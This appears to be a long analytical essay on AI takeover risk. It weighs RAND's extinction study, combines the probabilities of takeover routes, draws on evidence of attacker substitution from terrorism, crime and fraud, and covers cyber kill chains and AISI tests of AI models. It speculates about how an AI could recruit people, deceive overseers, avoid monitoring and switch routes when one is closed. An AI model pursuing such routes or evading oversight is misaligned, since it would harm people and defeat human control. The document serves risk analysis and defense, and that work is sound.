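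The Dutch example shows that a population can give up after losing very few people. It is less useful as a measure of how hard a takeover would be, because the bombing came after several days of fighting and a German army was in the country to enforce the surrender. An AI would also need a way to enforce a surrender. The occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting, whereas a takeover would be permanent.

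The Observatory found support for its concerns in the full report. The researchers saw serious risks in two of the three ways of starting a nuclear war: deceiving officials and seizing control of weapons. They did not count either as an extinction risk because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The Observatory took little comfort from this and thought the danger called for more than waiting to see.

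Some readers were unconvinced. One accused the Observatory of changing the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. He did not see how controlling the world would make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, and he thought that even a superhuman AI would have limited tools. He said critics should first name a strategy that would work. A defender of the Observatory answered that whoever controls a population can do what they like with it, and that an AI in permanent control would be in no hurry.

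It is fair to ask the critics for a strategy if they want to refute RAND's hypothesis that nobody can describe a conclusive extinction scenario. "Take control first, then kill everyone" doesn't explain how the AI would take control, which is the hard part. But the critics don't need a strategy to point out that findings about three routes don't directly apply to a fourth. Their sketch also shows that the study assumes the AI must kill people while they can still resist. An AI already in control would have time to find every remote community, and it could keep its human maintainers until it had built replacements. Remote communities and the need for human maintainers were the two main obstacles to extinction by disease.

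### The four capabilities

The researchers also listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction, and concluded that an AI lacking any of them would fail. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen signs that it can scheme and deceive. Because the list is meant to cover every scenario the team studied, it could also help in assessing routes they did not study. A separate question is which of the four an AI would need for a takeover that left people alive.

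| What the AI would need | The researchers' reason | Would a takeover need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | None of the scenarios could happen by accident | No, a desire for control or resources could be enough |
| Control of key physical systems | It has to launch weapons or run factories | Yes, though people could operate them on its behalf |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | It needs help, and enough time to finish | Usually, unless people hand over power willingly |
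| The ability to survive without human maintainers | It has to finish the job after society collapses | No, if the maintainers are still alive and working |

The list is a better guide to extinction than the verdicts where its reasoning does not depend on a particular weapon. An AI that kills the people who run its power stations will have to run them itself, whether it used a disease or something nobody has thought of. Most routes to extinction share this prerequisite, which is demanding because the AI would need robots that can maintain an entire industrial system. It could not hire people to do the work after killing everyone.

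But the list was drawn from three cases, and it does not fit even those perfectly. According to The Sociable, the researchers said the heating scenario would require at least large-scale chemical production, concealment and the objective of causing extinction. They did not include surviving without people, which is on the list. The gases would keep heating the planet whether or not any AI was still running, so an AI that did not mind being destroyed might not need to keep itself running.

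The requirement that an AI aim at extinction is also open to dispute. Soares, for example, expects extinction as a side effect. The researchers are probably right that nobody would produce enough heat-trapping gas by accident, but an AI could still cause extinction by covering the Earth in factories and power plants without caring what happened to the people living there. To do that, it would first need to reach a point where nobody could stop it, so the takeover is again the difficult step.

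Only control of physical systems and the ability to win people's help or escape their notice are likely to matter in most takeovers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly lists what AI would have to get much better at before people could lose control of it: planning over long periods by itself, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The list does not include wanting extinction or living without human maintainers. Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

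To use RAND's work against takeover, a skeptic would therefore have to show that an AI could not get access to physical systems or recruit enough people to operate them. The researchers treated these as requirements and did not estimate how hard they would be to meet. Their firmest conclusion, on nuclear weapons, does not address this, because it assumes that the AI already controls every warhead.

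## How much does ruling out one route lower the total risk?

Suppose everyone agrees that a particular route to AI takeover would fail. We can work out how much the total risk should then drop using five invented routes, each with a 10% chance of working if an AI tried it. The total risk here is the chance that at least one of the five would work. That is not quite the probability of a takeover, since an AI might never try, and any route missing from the list would add to the total.

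### How the chances combine

If the routes are independent, knowing whether one would work is no help in guessing about another. The chance that all of them fail is then the product of their separate chances of failing, and the chance that at least one works is whatever remains:

total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − p) for short

Here p is a route's chance of working, and ∏ means multiplying one term for each route. With five routes at 10% each, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, so the total risk is 41.0%.

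Real routes are unlikely to be independent, but the total risk has two limits however the routes are related. It is at least the largest single chance, because at least one route works whenever that one does. It is at most the sum of the chances, because the sum counts a case twice if two routes would both work. For the five routes, the limits are 10% and 50%.

The total is 10% if all five routes would work in exactly the same circumstances, so that an AI able to use one could use any of them, and 50% if no two routes would ever both work. Sotala's scenarios don't fit the second case because, as Sotala noted, an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power could also find a way to make itself far more powerful. Adding up the chances of his scenarios would therefore overstate the total.

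A shared prerequisite puts the total in between. Suppose all five routes need people who will do physical work for the AI, and there is a 20% chance that it could recruit them. Without these people every route would fail, and with them each would independently have a 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the total is now 20% × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19.4%.

The prerequisite also limits how much a longer list of routes can raise the total risk. Fifty independent routes at 10% each would make it 99.5% likely that at least one worked, but if all fifty needed the same recruits, the total could not exceed 20%. New routes therefore add much less than they seem to if they all depend on the same thing.

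### Closing a route

Defenders can sometimes make a route impossible. Vermeer's proposal to restrict the gases that heat the planet most is an attempt to do this. Closing a route prevents a disaster only if that route would have worked and every other route would have failed. The marginal value of closing a route, meaning the fall in total risk when the other routes stay the same, is therefore the probability that only that route would have worked.

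For five independent routes, the probability that only the closed route would work is 10% × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%, so closing it lowers the total from 41.0% to 34.4%. With the shared prerequisite, that probability is 20% × 0.5⁵, or about 0.6%, and the total falls only from 19.4% to 18.8%. If the routes work or fail together, closing one leaves the total at 10%. All three results assume that the attacker would turn to any route still open.

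Closing a route lowers the total risk more when fewer other routes remain open. In the shared-prerequisite case, closing the five routes one after another lowers the total by about 0.6, 1.3, 2.5, 5 and 10 percentage points. A government that judged each measure separately might never start, because the early ones would seem to achieve almost nothing. It could also overestimate its progress if it counted closed routes, since more than half of the risk would remain after it had closed four of the five.

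People seem to be bad at this kind of calculation. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. The overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk. Raising one of those chances from 4% to 9% is therefore better than raising another from 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is more than 4% × 80%. Participants divided the money too evenly and spent too little on the risks they were least likely to survive. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths suggested that decision makers should compare whole budgets, each labeled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of comparing interventions one at a time.

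A commenter objected that real risks are much smaller than the ones in the study, and that for risks of 10% or less, adding up the separate reductions is close enough. Elga agreed that the difference is modest for two such risks. But the approximation gets worse as the number of risks grows. With five independent routes at 10% each, closing one lowers the total risk by 6.6 percentage points, whereas adding would give 10. With the shared prerequisite, adding would overstate the reduction sixteenfold.

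### Learning that a route would have failed

A successful rebuttal shows that a route would have failed anyway, rather than closing it. That discovery can be evidence about the other routes. It might, for example, give information about whether an AI could recruit people, while restricting a gas would not.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. In the shared-prerequisite case, the hypothesis is that the AI could recruit people, and the evidence is that one route would fail:

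- The prior probability that it could recruit them is 20%.
- If it could, the route would have a 50% chance of failing.
- Overall, the route has a 90% chance of failing.
- The revised probability is 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 11.1%.

Four routes are left. If the AI could recruit people, the chance that at least one of the four would work is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.8%. The new total is 11.1% × 93.8%, or 10.4%. Closing the same route left a total of 18.8%. The difference comes entirely from the lower probability that the AI could recruit people.

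If the routes either all work or all fail, then finding that one fails means the others fail too, so the total risk falls to zero.

In every case, the new total risk is (T − p) ÷ (1 − p), where T is the original total and p is the original probability that the refuted route works. The probability that this route fails and some other route works is T − p. Dividing that by 1 − p, the probability that this route fails, gives the new total.

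| How the five routes are related | Original total | After closing one | After learning that one would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two would ever both work | 50.0% | 40.0% | 44.4% |
| Independent | 41.0% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Shared prerequisite | 19.4% | 18.8% | 10.4% |
| All work or all fail | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

If no two routes would both work, ruling out one raises the chance of each of the others from 10% to 11.1%. Two routes could exclude each other if one needed a single dominant AI and the other needed many rival AIs.

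The shortcut also shows that learning only that a route would fail can never lower the total by more than that route's own probability. This is the most defensible form of the proponents' reply. If they never gave the nanobots more than a 1% chance, then learning only that nanobots would fail should lower their total by at most one percentage point. Similarly, Kokotajlo guessed that the diamondoid version had only about a 5% chance, so proof that it would fail should lower his 50% for some very powerful nanofactory by less than three points.

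Several failures can be much more informative than one. In the shared-prerequisite case, learning that three of the five routes would fail leaves a total risk of 2.3%, compared with 19.0% if the routes were independent. Each failure makes it less likely that the AI could recruit people at all. RAND's study would not support so large a revision, because it concerned extinction rather than takeover and only one of its three verdicts was a clear rejection. Early refutations are also weaker evidence if skeptics start with the weakest routes.

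### Specific and general reasons

People who learn that a route would fail usually also learn why, and the reason can change the result considerably. In the shared-prerequisite case, a route can fail because the AI can't recruit anyone or because of a problem in the route's own technical steps. Proving only the technical problem gives no evidence about recruitment, so the total falls to 18.8%, the same as if someone had closed the route. Proving that the AI couldn't recruit anyone brings the total to zero. The 10.4% figure applies when people know that the route would fail but not why, and is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely each explanation is.

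A thorough explanation of why one route is difficult can make the rebuttal less important for the overall risk. titotal uses the chemistry of diamond, not the AI's general abilities, to explain why the diamondoid design would be so difficult, so the explanation gives little reason to doubt the AI's other plans. If diamondoid research had failed for unknown reasons, its failure would be better evidence against other plans that relied on unfamiliar engineering.

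A general reason doesn't have to be conclusive to matter. An argument that lowered the chance of recruitment only from 20% to 18% would lower the total to 17.4%, a reduction about three times as large as that from a conclusive argument against a single route's technical steps. Skeptics who want to change a proponent's overall estimate would therefore often do better to offer modest evidence against something that most routes need than to refute the scenario the proponent happened to mention.

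Ruling out one route lowers the total risk a lot when that route carries most of the risk. Suppose one route has a 30% chance of working, four others have a 2% chance each, and all five are independent. The total risk is 35.4%, and a rebuttal that rules out only the most likely route would lower it to 7.8%. The size of the reduction therefore depends on how likely a proponent thinks each route is, which proponents rarely write down. Someone who thinks hacking is by far the most likely route should care a great deal about a good objection to it, even if the objection applies to no other route.

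A reason that applies to many routes can also be mistaken for one that applies to all of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds this weakness in an argument that the danger lies in human frailty, which is necessary for some AI catastrophes but may not be for all. Defining frailty to include every possible bad decision would make the claim true but trivial. Likewise, "the AI would need human help" sounds like a requirement for every route, but it could be trivial if "help" includes everything from building a virus to paying an electricity bill.

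Ruling out a prerequisite lowers the total risk less when only some of the routes share it. If three of the five routes needed recruits and the other two were independent of them and of each other, the total would be 33.2%. Proof that the AI could not recruit anyone would reduce it to 19.0%. Sotala's gradual handover is a plausible example of a route that would remain, because people in that scenario put the AI in charge without any recruitment.

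### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers have dealt with the same mathematics for decades. A nuclear plant has spare emergency generators so that the failure of one does not leave it without power. If each generator fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, two will fail together once in 10,000 times. In practice, one cause, such as a bad maintenance procedure, can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

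The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for it. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, called β, comes from causes that disable all the components at once. If Q is the chance that one generator fails, the chance that two fail together is:

((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

If Q is 1% and β is 10%, the probability of losing both generators is about 0.11%, or roughly 1 in 925. That is almost eleven times what it would be if the generators failed independently.

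The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which can also represent cases where only some of a larger group fail. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains how NRC analysts judge the seriousness of a fault an inspector has found. Once one generator has failed, they raise the estimated chance that its twin would also fail, from 1% to about 11% with the figures above.

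Learning that one takeover route would fail raises the chance that the others would fail too, because a missing prerequisite can be a common cause of failure. In the example, the AI lacks recruits in 89% of the cases in which a given route fails, so learning of that failure raises each remaining route's chance of failing from 90% to 94.4%.

Engineers worry about common causes of failure because one can disable a safety system and its spare together, when either would have been enough to protect the plant. With several takeover routes, any one that works is enough to cause the disaster. So if each route's chance of success is fixed, a common cause that makes routes fail together lowers the total risk.

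Safety measures can guard separate routes or the same route. Suppose five safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. If each guards a separate route, the chance that at least one fails is 41% when failures are independent and 10% when they always happen together. If all five guard the same route, so that an attacker must get past every one, the chance that they all fail is 1 in 100,000 when failures are independent and 10% when they always happen together.

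*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers layered safeguards and concludes that ten techniques that always fail together would protect no better than one. It recommends that researchers often favor techniques that fail in different ways from the others, even if they are individually less reliable. That is good advice for layers of protection but not for guarding separate routes, where one reliable safeguard covering all of them could be better than a different one for each.

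It is hard to tell by inspection whether failures are independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately so that the others can outvote a mistake. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same difficult parts. It also reports a newer study of programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems in five programming languages. Taking the majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. That study is a preprint awaiting peer review.

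These findings are about software, but they suggest that takeover routes could be linked even if they share no equipment, people or technology. The same AI would be planning all of them, so one mistaken belief, for example about how people react to threats, could spoil several plans at once. The 41.0% total, which assumes independent routes with a 10% chance each, would then be too high.

The hardest judgment is how broadly to describe a failure, and the NRC has argued about this with plant operators for years. In one of its examples, a diesel generator failed to start in a monthly test because paint had jammed two rods in its fuel linkage. Nobody had recently painted the other generator, so an operator could say the problem was confined to one machine. The NRC's analysts instead attribute it to the staff's failure to check that equipment worked after maintenance, which could have affected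 the other generator with or without paint. In another case, a generator leaked oil because someone had left a plastic shipping plug where a metal cap belonged. The other four generators had the right caps, but the analysts still treated poor control of parts as a shared cause.

A rebuttal of a takeover route can also be described narrowly or broadly. Moriarty's team might have struggled because diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare, because all experiments at that scale are slow, or because new technology usually takes longer than its designers expect. The first explanation applies to almost nothing else, while the last would count against nearly every route that needs a new invention. All three could be true, and people who doubt the takeover risk will be tempted to choose the broadest, while those who argue for it will be tempted to choose the narrowest.

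The NRC leans toward broad descriptions, and will not treat a successful test of the second generator as proof that it was safe from the shared cause. This is the cautious choice for a regulator because it means expecting more equipment to fail. The NRC admits that its estimates pool failures with many different causes, so they can be too high or too low in a particular case.

For takeover routes, the broad description is less cautious because it means expecting more of the AI's plans to fail. We also have no past takeovers from which to estimate β, so the strength of the link between routes is a matter of judgment. A skeptic who relies on a broad reason should be able to identify the step in each of the other routes where it applies.

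## What does an attacker do when one route is closed?

An attacker who finds one route blocked can look for another. Economists call this switch substitution, and criminologists call it displacement. Accidents involve no such switching. A sprinkler system limits fires without making floods any more likely, so its benefit does not depend on what else might go wrong.

An attacker who could try every route would succeed whenever at least one of them worked. But a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the attacker may have to choose a single route. Suppose three routes have a 30%, a 25% and a 5% chance of working. A well-informed attacker takes the first and succeeds 30% of the time. If defenders close that route, the attacker takes the second and succeeds 25% of the time. Closing only the 5% route doesn't change the attacker's chance of success, because the attacker would not have used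 it.

Three independent accidents with the same chances behave quite differently:

| What defenders close | Chance of at least one accident | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.1% | 30% |
| The 30% route | 28.8% | 25% |
| The 25% route | 33.5% | 30% |
| The 5% route | 47.5% | 30% |
| Both the 30% and the 25% routes | 5% | 5% |

Closing any route reduces the risk from accidents. An attacker, however, picks the route most likely to work, so closing the best one lowers the risk only by the gap between it and the next best, here from 30% to 25%. Closing the 25% route alone gains nothing, but if the 30% route is already closed, it lowers the risk by 20 points, to 5%. Perfecting the defenses on the 30% route is also wasteful, because the attacker switches to the 25% route once the first route's chance of working drops below 25%.

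Real attackers may give up, be set back by switching, or misjudge their chances. Researchers have measured how much attackers substitute one route for another in several settings, and the results vary widely.

### Airport metal detectors

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. The economist William Landes studied US hijackings from 1961 to 1976 and estimated that there would have been over 2.7 more per quarter without the detectors, according to Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*. The detectors may not explain the whole drop. Landes noted in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that courts had begun to impose sentences averaging almost 30 years.

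Landes counted only hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, also examined other kinds of terrorist attack. They used quarterly counts of attacks involving more than one country, from 1968 to 1988, and modeled the different kinds together, so that a change in one could show up in the others. They then tested whether each count shifted when a new policy began. After the detectors arrived, there were fewer hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but more kidnappings, assassinations, and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages.

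Gaibulloev and Sandler report that hijackings fell by just over twelve per quarter, while other hostage-takings rose by about four, and eventually by just over five. So the other hostage-takings made up for between a third and a half of the drop in hijackings.

The results look worse when casualties are taken into account. A later update found about nine more attacks with casualties per quarter in the short run and about twelve more in the long run. The attacks that replaced hijackings often killed many people, which hijackings before September 2001 seldom did. An attacker's second choice can therefore do more harm than the first. The three-route example leaves this out because it covers only whether the attacker succeeds.

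Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, think the switch from hijackings to kidnappings makes sense because both offer much the same rewards: a ransom, the release of prisoners and a lot of publicity. They describe a similar change after the United States fortified its embassies, when attackers struck less often inside the compounds and more often at diplomats outside them. The metal detectors also became less effective, as some hijackers used plastic guns and others threatened to ignite bottles of liquid they claimed was flammable.

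This evidence is suggestive but not very strong. Airports around the world adopted the detectors at about the same time, so there is no good comparison group, and terrorism was changing for other reasons during the 1970s. Public Safety Canada summarized a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. The reviewers concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings and that terrorists may substitute other attacks. The fall in hijackings is therefore better established than the rise in other attacks.

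### Ordinary crime

Studies of ordinary crime have found much less switching. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder to commit in a particular setting, for example by fitting better locks. In 102 of the evaluations, they could check whether crime had moved elsewhere or changed form, and they found such displacement in 26% of 574 observations.

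In 27%, they found the opposite effect, with crime also falling in places or categories that the measure did not cover. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. On the Kirkholt housing estate in England, for example, burglaries fell across the whole estate, although only some of the houses got extra protection. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing and Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* both offer the explanation that offenders often know about a new measure without knowing how far it extends, so they avoid more than they need to.

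The 26% is a share of the observations, so it doesn't mean that 26% of the prevented crimes happened somewhere else. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers judged whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The Center recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. A rise in burglary on the next street could have had another cause. Evaluators can also miss crime that moves to a place they aren't watching or changes to a kind they aren't counting. Even so, the review is good evidence against the common belief that displacement is inevitable. When crime does move, the increase elsewhere tends to be smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

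One of the best-known cases of people not switching to another method comes from research on suicide. Britain gradually removed carbon monoxide from its household gas supply during the 1960s and 1970s. Clarke and Mayhew (1988) found in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they were rising in most other European countries. Household gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Kreitman (1976) found in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* that deaths from gas had fallen markedly among both sexes and in every age group. Overall suicide rates rose in Scotland and the Netherlands when their gas supplies changed, and Clarke and Mayhew (1989) examined in *Crime as Opportunity* whether that rise had hidden a similar benefit.

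### Payment cards

Thieves used to copy the magnetic stripe on a bank card and make a counterfeit. Britain responded with chip cards, which customers use with a PIN. Over the following 20 years, losses to counterfeit cards fell by 95%, according to Credit Connect's *Chip and PIN hits 20 year milestone*. But a chip protects a card only when someone puts it in a reader, and a thief shopping online needs only the card's details. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows what has happened over the past decade:

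| UK-issued cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Losses to remote purchase fraud (online, phone and mail order) | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Cases of remote purchase fraud | 1.44 million | 3.20 million |
| Average loss per remote purchase case | £300 | £132 |
| Losses to all card fraud | £618.1m | £594.9m |
| Card fraud per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |

Remote purchase fraud now costs about 90 times as much as counterfeiting. Some of it probably replaced counterfeiting, but online shopping grew enormously over the same years and would have attracted thieves anyway. Counterfeit losses fell by £32 million between 2016 and 2025, but remote purchase losses fell too, so the table gives little sign that counterfeiters have been moving online recently. Criminals still take counterfeit cards to countries that have not adopted chip and PIN.

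Banks have since made online fraud harder by sending customers one-time passcodes to confirm a purchase. Criminals respond by tricking customers into revealing the codes. UK Finance credits the extra checks with lowering the average loss, so criminals now need more than twice as many cases to steal about the same amount. This makes more work for the criminals, but many more people now have to deal with being defrauded.

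Fraud has also shifted from stealing card details to persuading people to send the money themselves. Between 2020 and 2025, losses from payments that victims were persuaded to make rose from £420.7 million to £576.4 million, while losses from payments the account holder had not authorized fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million. Total losses rose slightly, from £1.20 billion to £1.28 billion.

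Criminals have also changed tactics within this newer kind of fraud. In 2020, scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else, such as a solicitor, caused more than half of the losses. Banks can catch some of these scams by checking that the name matches the account, and by 2025 the share had fallen below a quarter. Losses rose instead in scams where the victim intends to pay the criminal, for example for a fake investment. A name check helps little with these because the account is in the name the victim expects.

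UK Finance represents the banks and wants technology and telecoms companies to take more responsibility for fraud, so it has an interest in emphasizing scams that begin on those companies' services. Its members report the losses, which it does not adjust for inflation. With that adjustment, the total would have fallen since 2020. The figures are therefore consistent with criminals continuing to find new methods but not fully making up for what they had lost.

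### What decides whether an attacker switches

The cases differ partly in how persistent the people were. Even a strong motive may not last. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that people choose suicide when their moral restraints are weakened and they have a method that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. A burglar who sees a new lock can give up, but a terrorist group can plan for years, and professional fraudsters will look for a new method because they still want an income.

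The effect of closing a route also depends on how well the next one serves the same purpose. Kidnapping was a close substitute for hijacking, which made the switch easy. If the next best route had worked only 5% of the time, closing the best one in the example would have cut the risk from 30% to 5%. Defenders therefore gain most from closing a route that works far better than the alternatives. When several routes work about equally well, defenders have to close all of them to gain much.

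Switching to even a close substitute can lower an attacker's chance of success, because preparation takes time and defenders may discover it. Suppose the attacker needs four months to prepare the 25% route, and each month there is a 5% chance that defenders notice and stop the plan. The chance of staying hidden for all four months is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the attacker now succeeds only 20.4% of the time. Closing the best route has lowered the risk by almost ten points, about twice as much as when the attacker could switch immediately. If the preparation took a year, the attacker would succeed 13.5% of the time. An attacker who had prepared both routes beforehand would have no delay and would still succeed 25% of the time.

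Attackers also act on what they believe about the defenses, which may be wrong. If defenders secretly closed the 30% route, the attacker would still choose it and fail. Kirkholt's burglars made the opposite mistake and avoided houses with no extra protection. A visible defense can therefore deter attacks on targets it doesn't protect, and a hidden one can catch attackers who don't know about it. Both effects weaken as attackers become better informed.

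### Which case would an AI resemble?

All of this evidence is about people. Most takeover arguments assume a highly capable AI with a fixed goal, such as acquiring resources, that it could pursue in many ways. Such an AI would not lose interest overnight, and it would have no reason to find one method more repugnant than another. It would therefore be much more like an organized terrorist group or a professional fraudster than the people in the gas study or an opportunistic burglar.

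Walter Enders, the economist who ran the metal detector study with Todd Sandler, expected terrorist groups to manage scarce resources much as businesses do. If one type of attack takes more resources, "rational terrorists will substitute into other similar types of attacks," he said in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources*. A very capable AI should be better at this than any terrorist group, because it could compare more options, keep several plans ready, and wait for a better opportunity if nothing was working. On the full-substitution view, closing the AI's best route lowers its chance of success only by the difference between that route and the next best, which could be tiny if it has many good routes.

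The argument that closing a route still protects people starts from the same economics, since an attacker with limited resources can usually carry out fewer attacks when each one takes more resources. This fits the metal detector study, where terrorists had a strong incentive to switch, but other hostage-takings replaced fewer than half of the hijackings. Card fraud also fell by about a third relative to spending, even though criminals kept changing their methods.

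An AI's next best route might be much worse than its best. Current models are far better at hacking than at anything that needs a laboratory, so an AI that could no longer rely on hacking might have to rely on people, who are slow and might report it. If so, better computer security would lower the risk by more than a few points. The gap between hacking and other routes could shrink as AI systems improve at other things.

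How much a delay protects people depends on what the AI would lose by waiting. The systems in Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs" would lose too much, so closing a route might push them to attack at once by one less likely to succeed. An AI with no rivals and no deadline would lose little, so delay would help only if defenders used the time well or the AI risked exposure while it prepared.

An AI that does not know what its developers are monitoring might hold back even on unprotected routes, as the Kirkholt burglars did, because testing the defenses could expose it. This depends on the AI staying uncertain. A very capable AI might work out exactly where the monitoring stops, so human offenders' caution is weak evidence of how such an AI would behave.

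Defenders can also try to reduce an attacker's resources. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler contrast defensive measures, which make particular attacks harder, with proactive ones, which target a group's people, money and equipment. Proactive measures leave less for every kind of attack, so the group can't easily avoid their effects by switching methods, but they can provoke a backlash that brings it new recruits. The closest equivalent for an AI would be to limit the money and computing power it could obtain, which would make every route that needs them harder.

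## Does an attacker need only one route to work?

Security experts often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Similarly, Schneier argues that attack is easier than defense on the internet partly because attackers choose when and how to strike, while defenders have to secure themselves against every type of attack. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, applies the same saying to AI.

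It is true that an attacker needs only one route to work, but the saying leaves out how much the attacker has to do along that route. A burglar needs only one way into the house, but still has to open the safe and leave before anyone calls the police. In an attack tree, the saying covers the OR nodes, where any one branch is enough, but not the AND nodes, where every branch must succeed.

Richard Bejtlich, a computer security instructor, made the opposite case in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009). He wrote that the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators of the intruder's presence" to start responding, and called this the intruder's dilemma. It gets worse as the intruder succeeds, because someone is more likely to notice a break-in that has spread to many computers. But he added that the dilemma depends on how much the defenders can see, which security teams often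 can't control because other departments own the computers.

### The kill chain

The best-known version of this reply comes from the defense company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, borrowed the military term "kill chain" for the ordered stages an intrusion must pass through, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop it. They listed seven:

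| Stage | What the intruder does | What could expose or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses targets and learns about them, for example from conference websites | Records of unusual visits to a website |
| Weaponization | Hides malicious code in something deliverable, such as a document | A scanner that recognizes the packaging on arrival |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target, for example by e-mail | A mail filter or an alert employee |
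| Exploitation | Sets off the code, through a software flaw or a user's mistake | An up-to-date patch |
| Installation | Leaves a program behind that keeps the access open | Monitoring software on the computer |
| Command and control | Connects the program to a server that sends it instructions | A firewall that blocks the connection |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the attack was for, usually stealing data | Activity logs and decoy systems |

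Hutchins and his colleagues concluded that well-funded intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders", because blocking any one stage stops an intrusion. Intruders who try again also tend to reuse tools, which defenders may recognize.

Their evidence is a series of three attempts on Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The first was an e-mail about an aerospace conference, with a document that exploited a flaw Adobe had not yet patched. A similar e-mail arrived the next day from the same address. The third came more than two weeks later, with a new sender, new recipients and the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". It exploited a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker did not yet know about. But the intruders had sent it through the same internet address as the second e-mail and hidden the same program inside. The defenders recognized the address and the program and blocked the e-mail.

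This is one company's account of a success, and Lockheed Martin's security team was presumably much better than most. Hutchins and colleagues' argument also depends on intruders having to reuse their tools because building new ones for every attempt is too expensive. An AI that could write a new set of tools for a few dollars would have much less reason to reuse old ones.

### How many attempts does detection leave?

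Suppose an intruder has an 80% chance of getting through each of the seven stages unseen, and the stages are independent. The chance of getting through all seven is 0.8⁷, or 21%, so defenses that each miss the intruder 80% of the time still stop the intruder about four times in five.

An intruder who makes one attempt has a 21% chance of success. If the intruder can make ten independent attempts, each with the same chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 90%. If the first detection ends the campaign, the chance stays at 21% however many attempts the intruder had planned. The saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once and the reply to it are therefore both right, under different assumptions about what happens after a detection.

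Most real cases lie in between. Let p be the chance that one attempt gets through, and d the chance that a detection ends the campaign for good. If the intruder otherwise keeps trying for as long as it takes, the chance of eventual success is:

p ÷ (p + d(1 − p))

With p at 21%, the results are:

| Chance that a detection ends the campaign | Chance that the intruder eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
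| 100% | 21% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 0% | 100% |

A defender who catches 79% of attempts but rarely stops the intruder from coming back will probably lose. Money would often be better spent on removing intruders completely than on raising the chance of catching each one.

The formula treats every attempt as equally likely to work, but both sides learn. Lockheed Martin's defenders knew more after each e-mail. If they could halve the next attempt's chance of success after every detection, the intruder would have only a 36% chance of succeeding in ten attempts.

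Intruders can learn too, or keep part of what they gained. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that built on another model's progress, which saved time and money. RAND's researchers warn that AI agents could do the same with systems whose owners have only partly patched them or have not fully dealt with an earlier incident. An intruder that starts with three of the seven stages complete has only four left to pass, which raises its chance of success from 21% to 41%.

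### Tests with nobody watching

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI models can complete a long cyberattack by themselves. Its test network, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's systems, and an attacker needs 32 steps to go from reconnaissance to controlling the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take people 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

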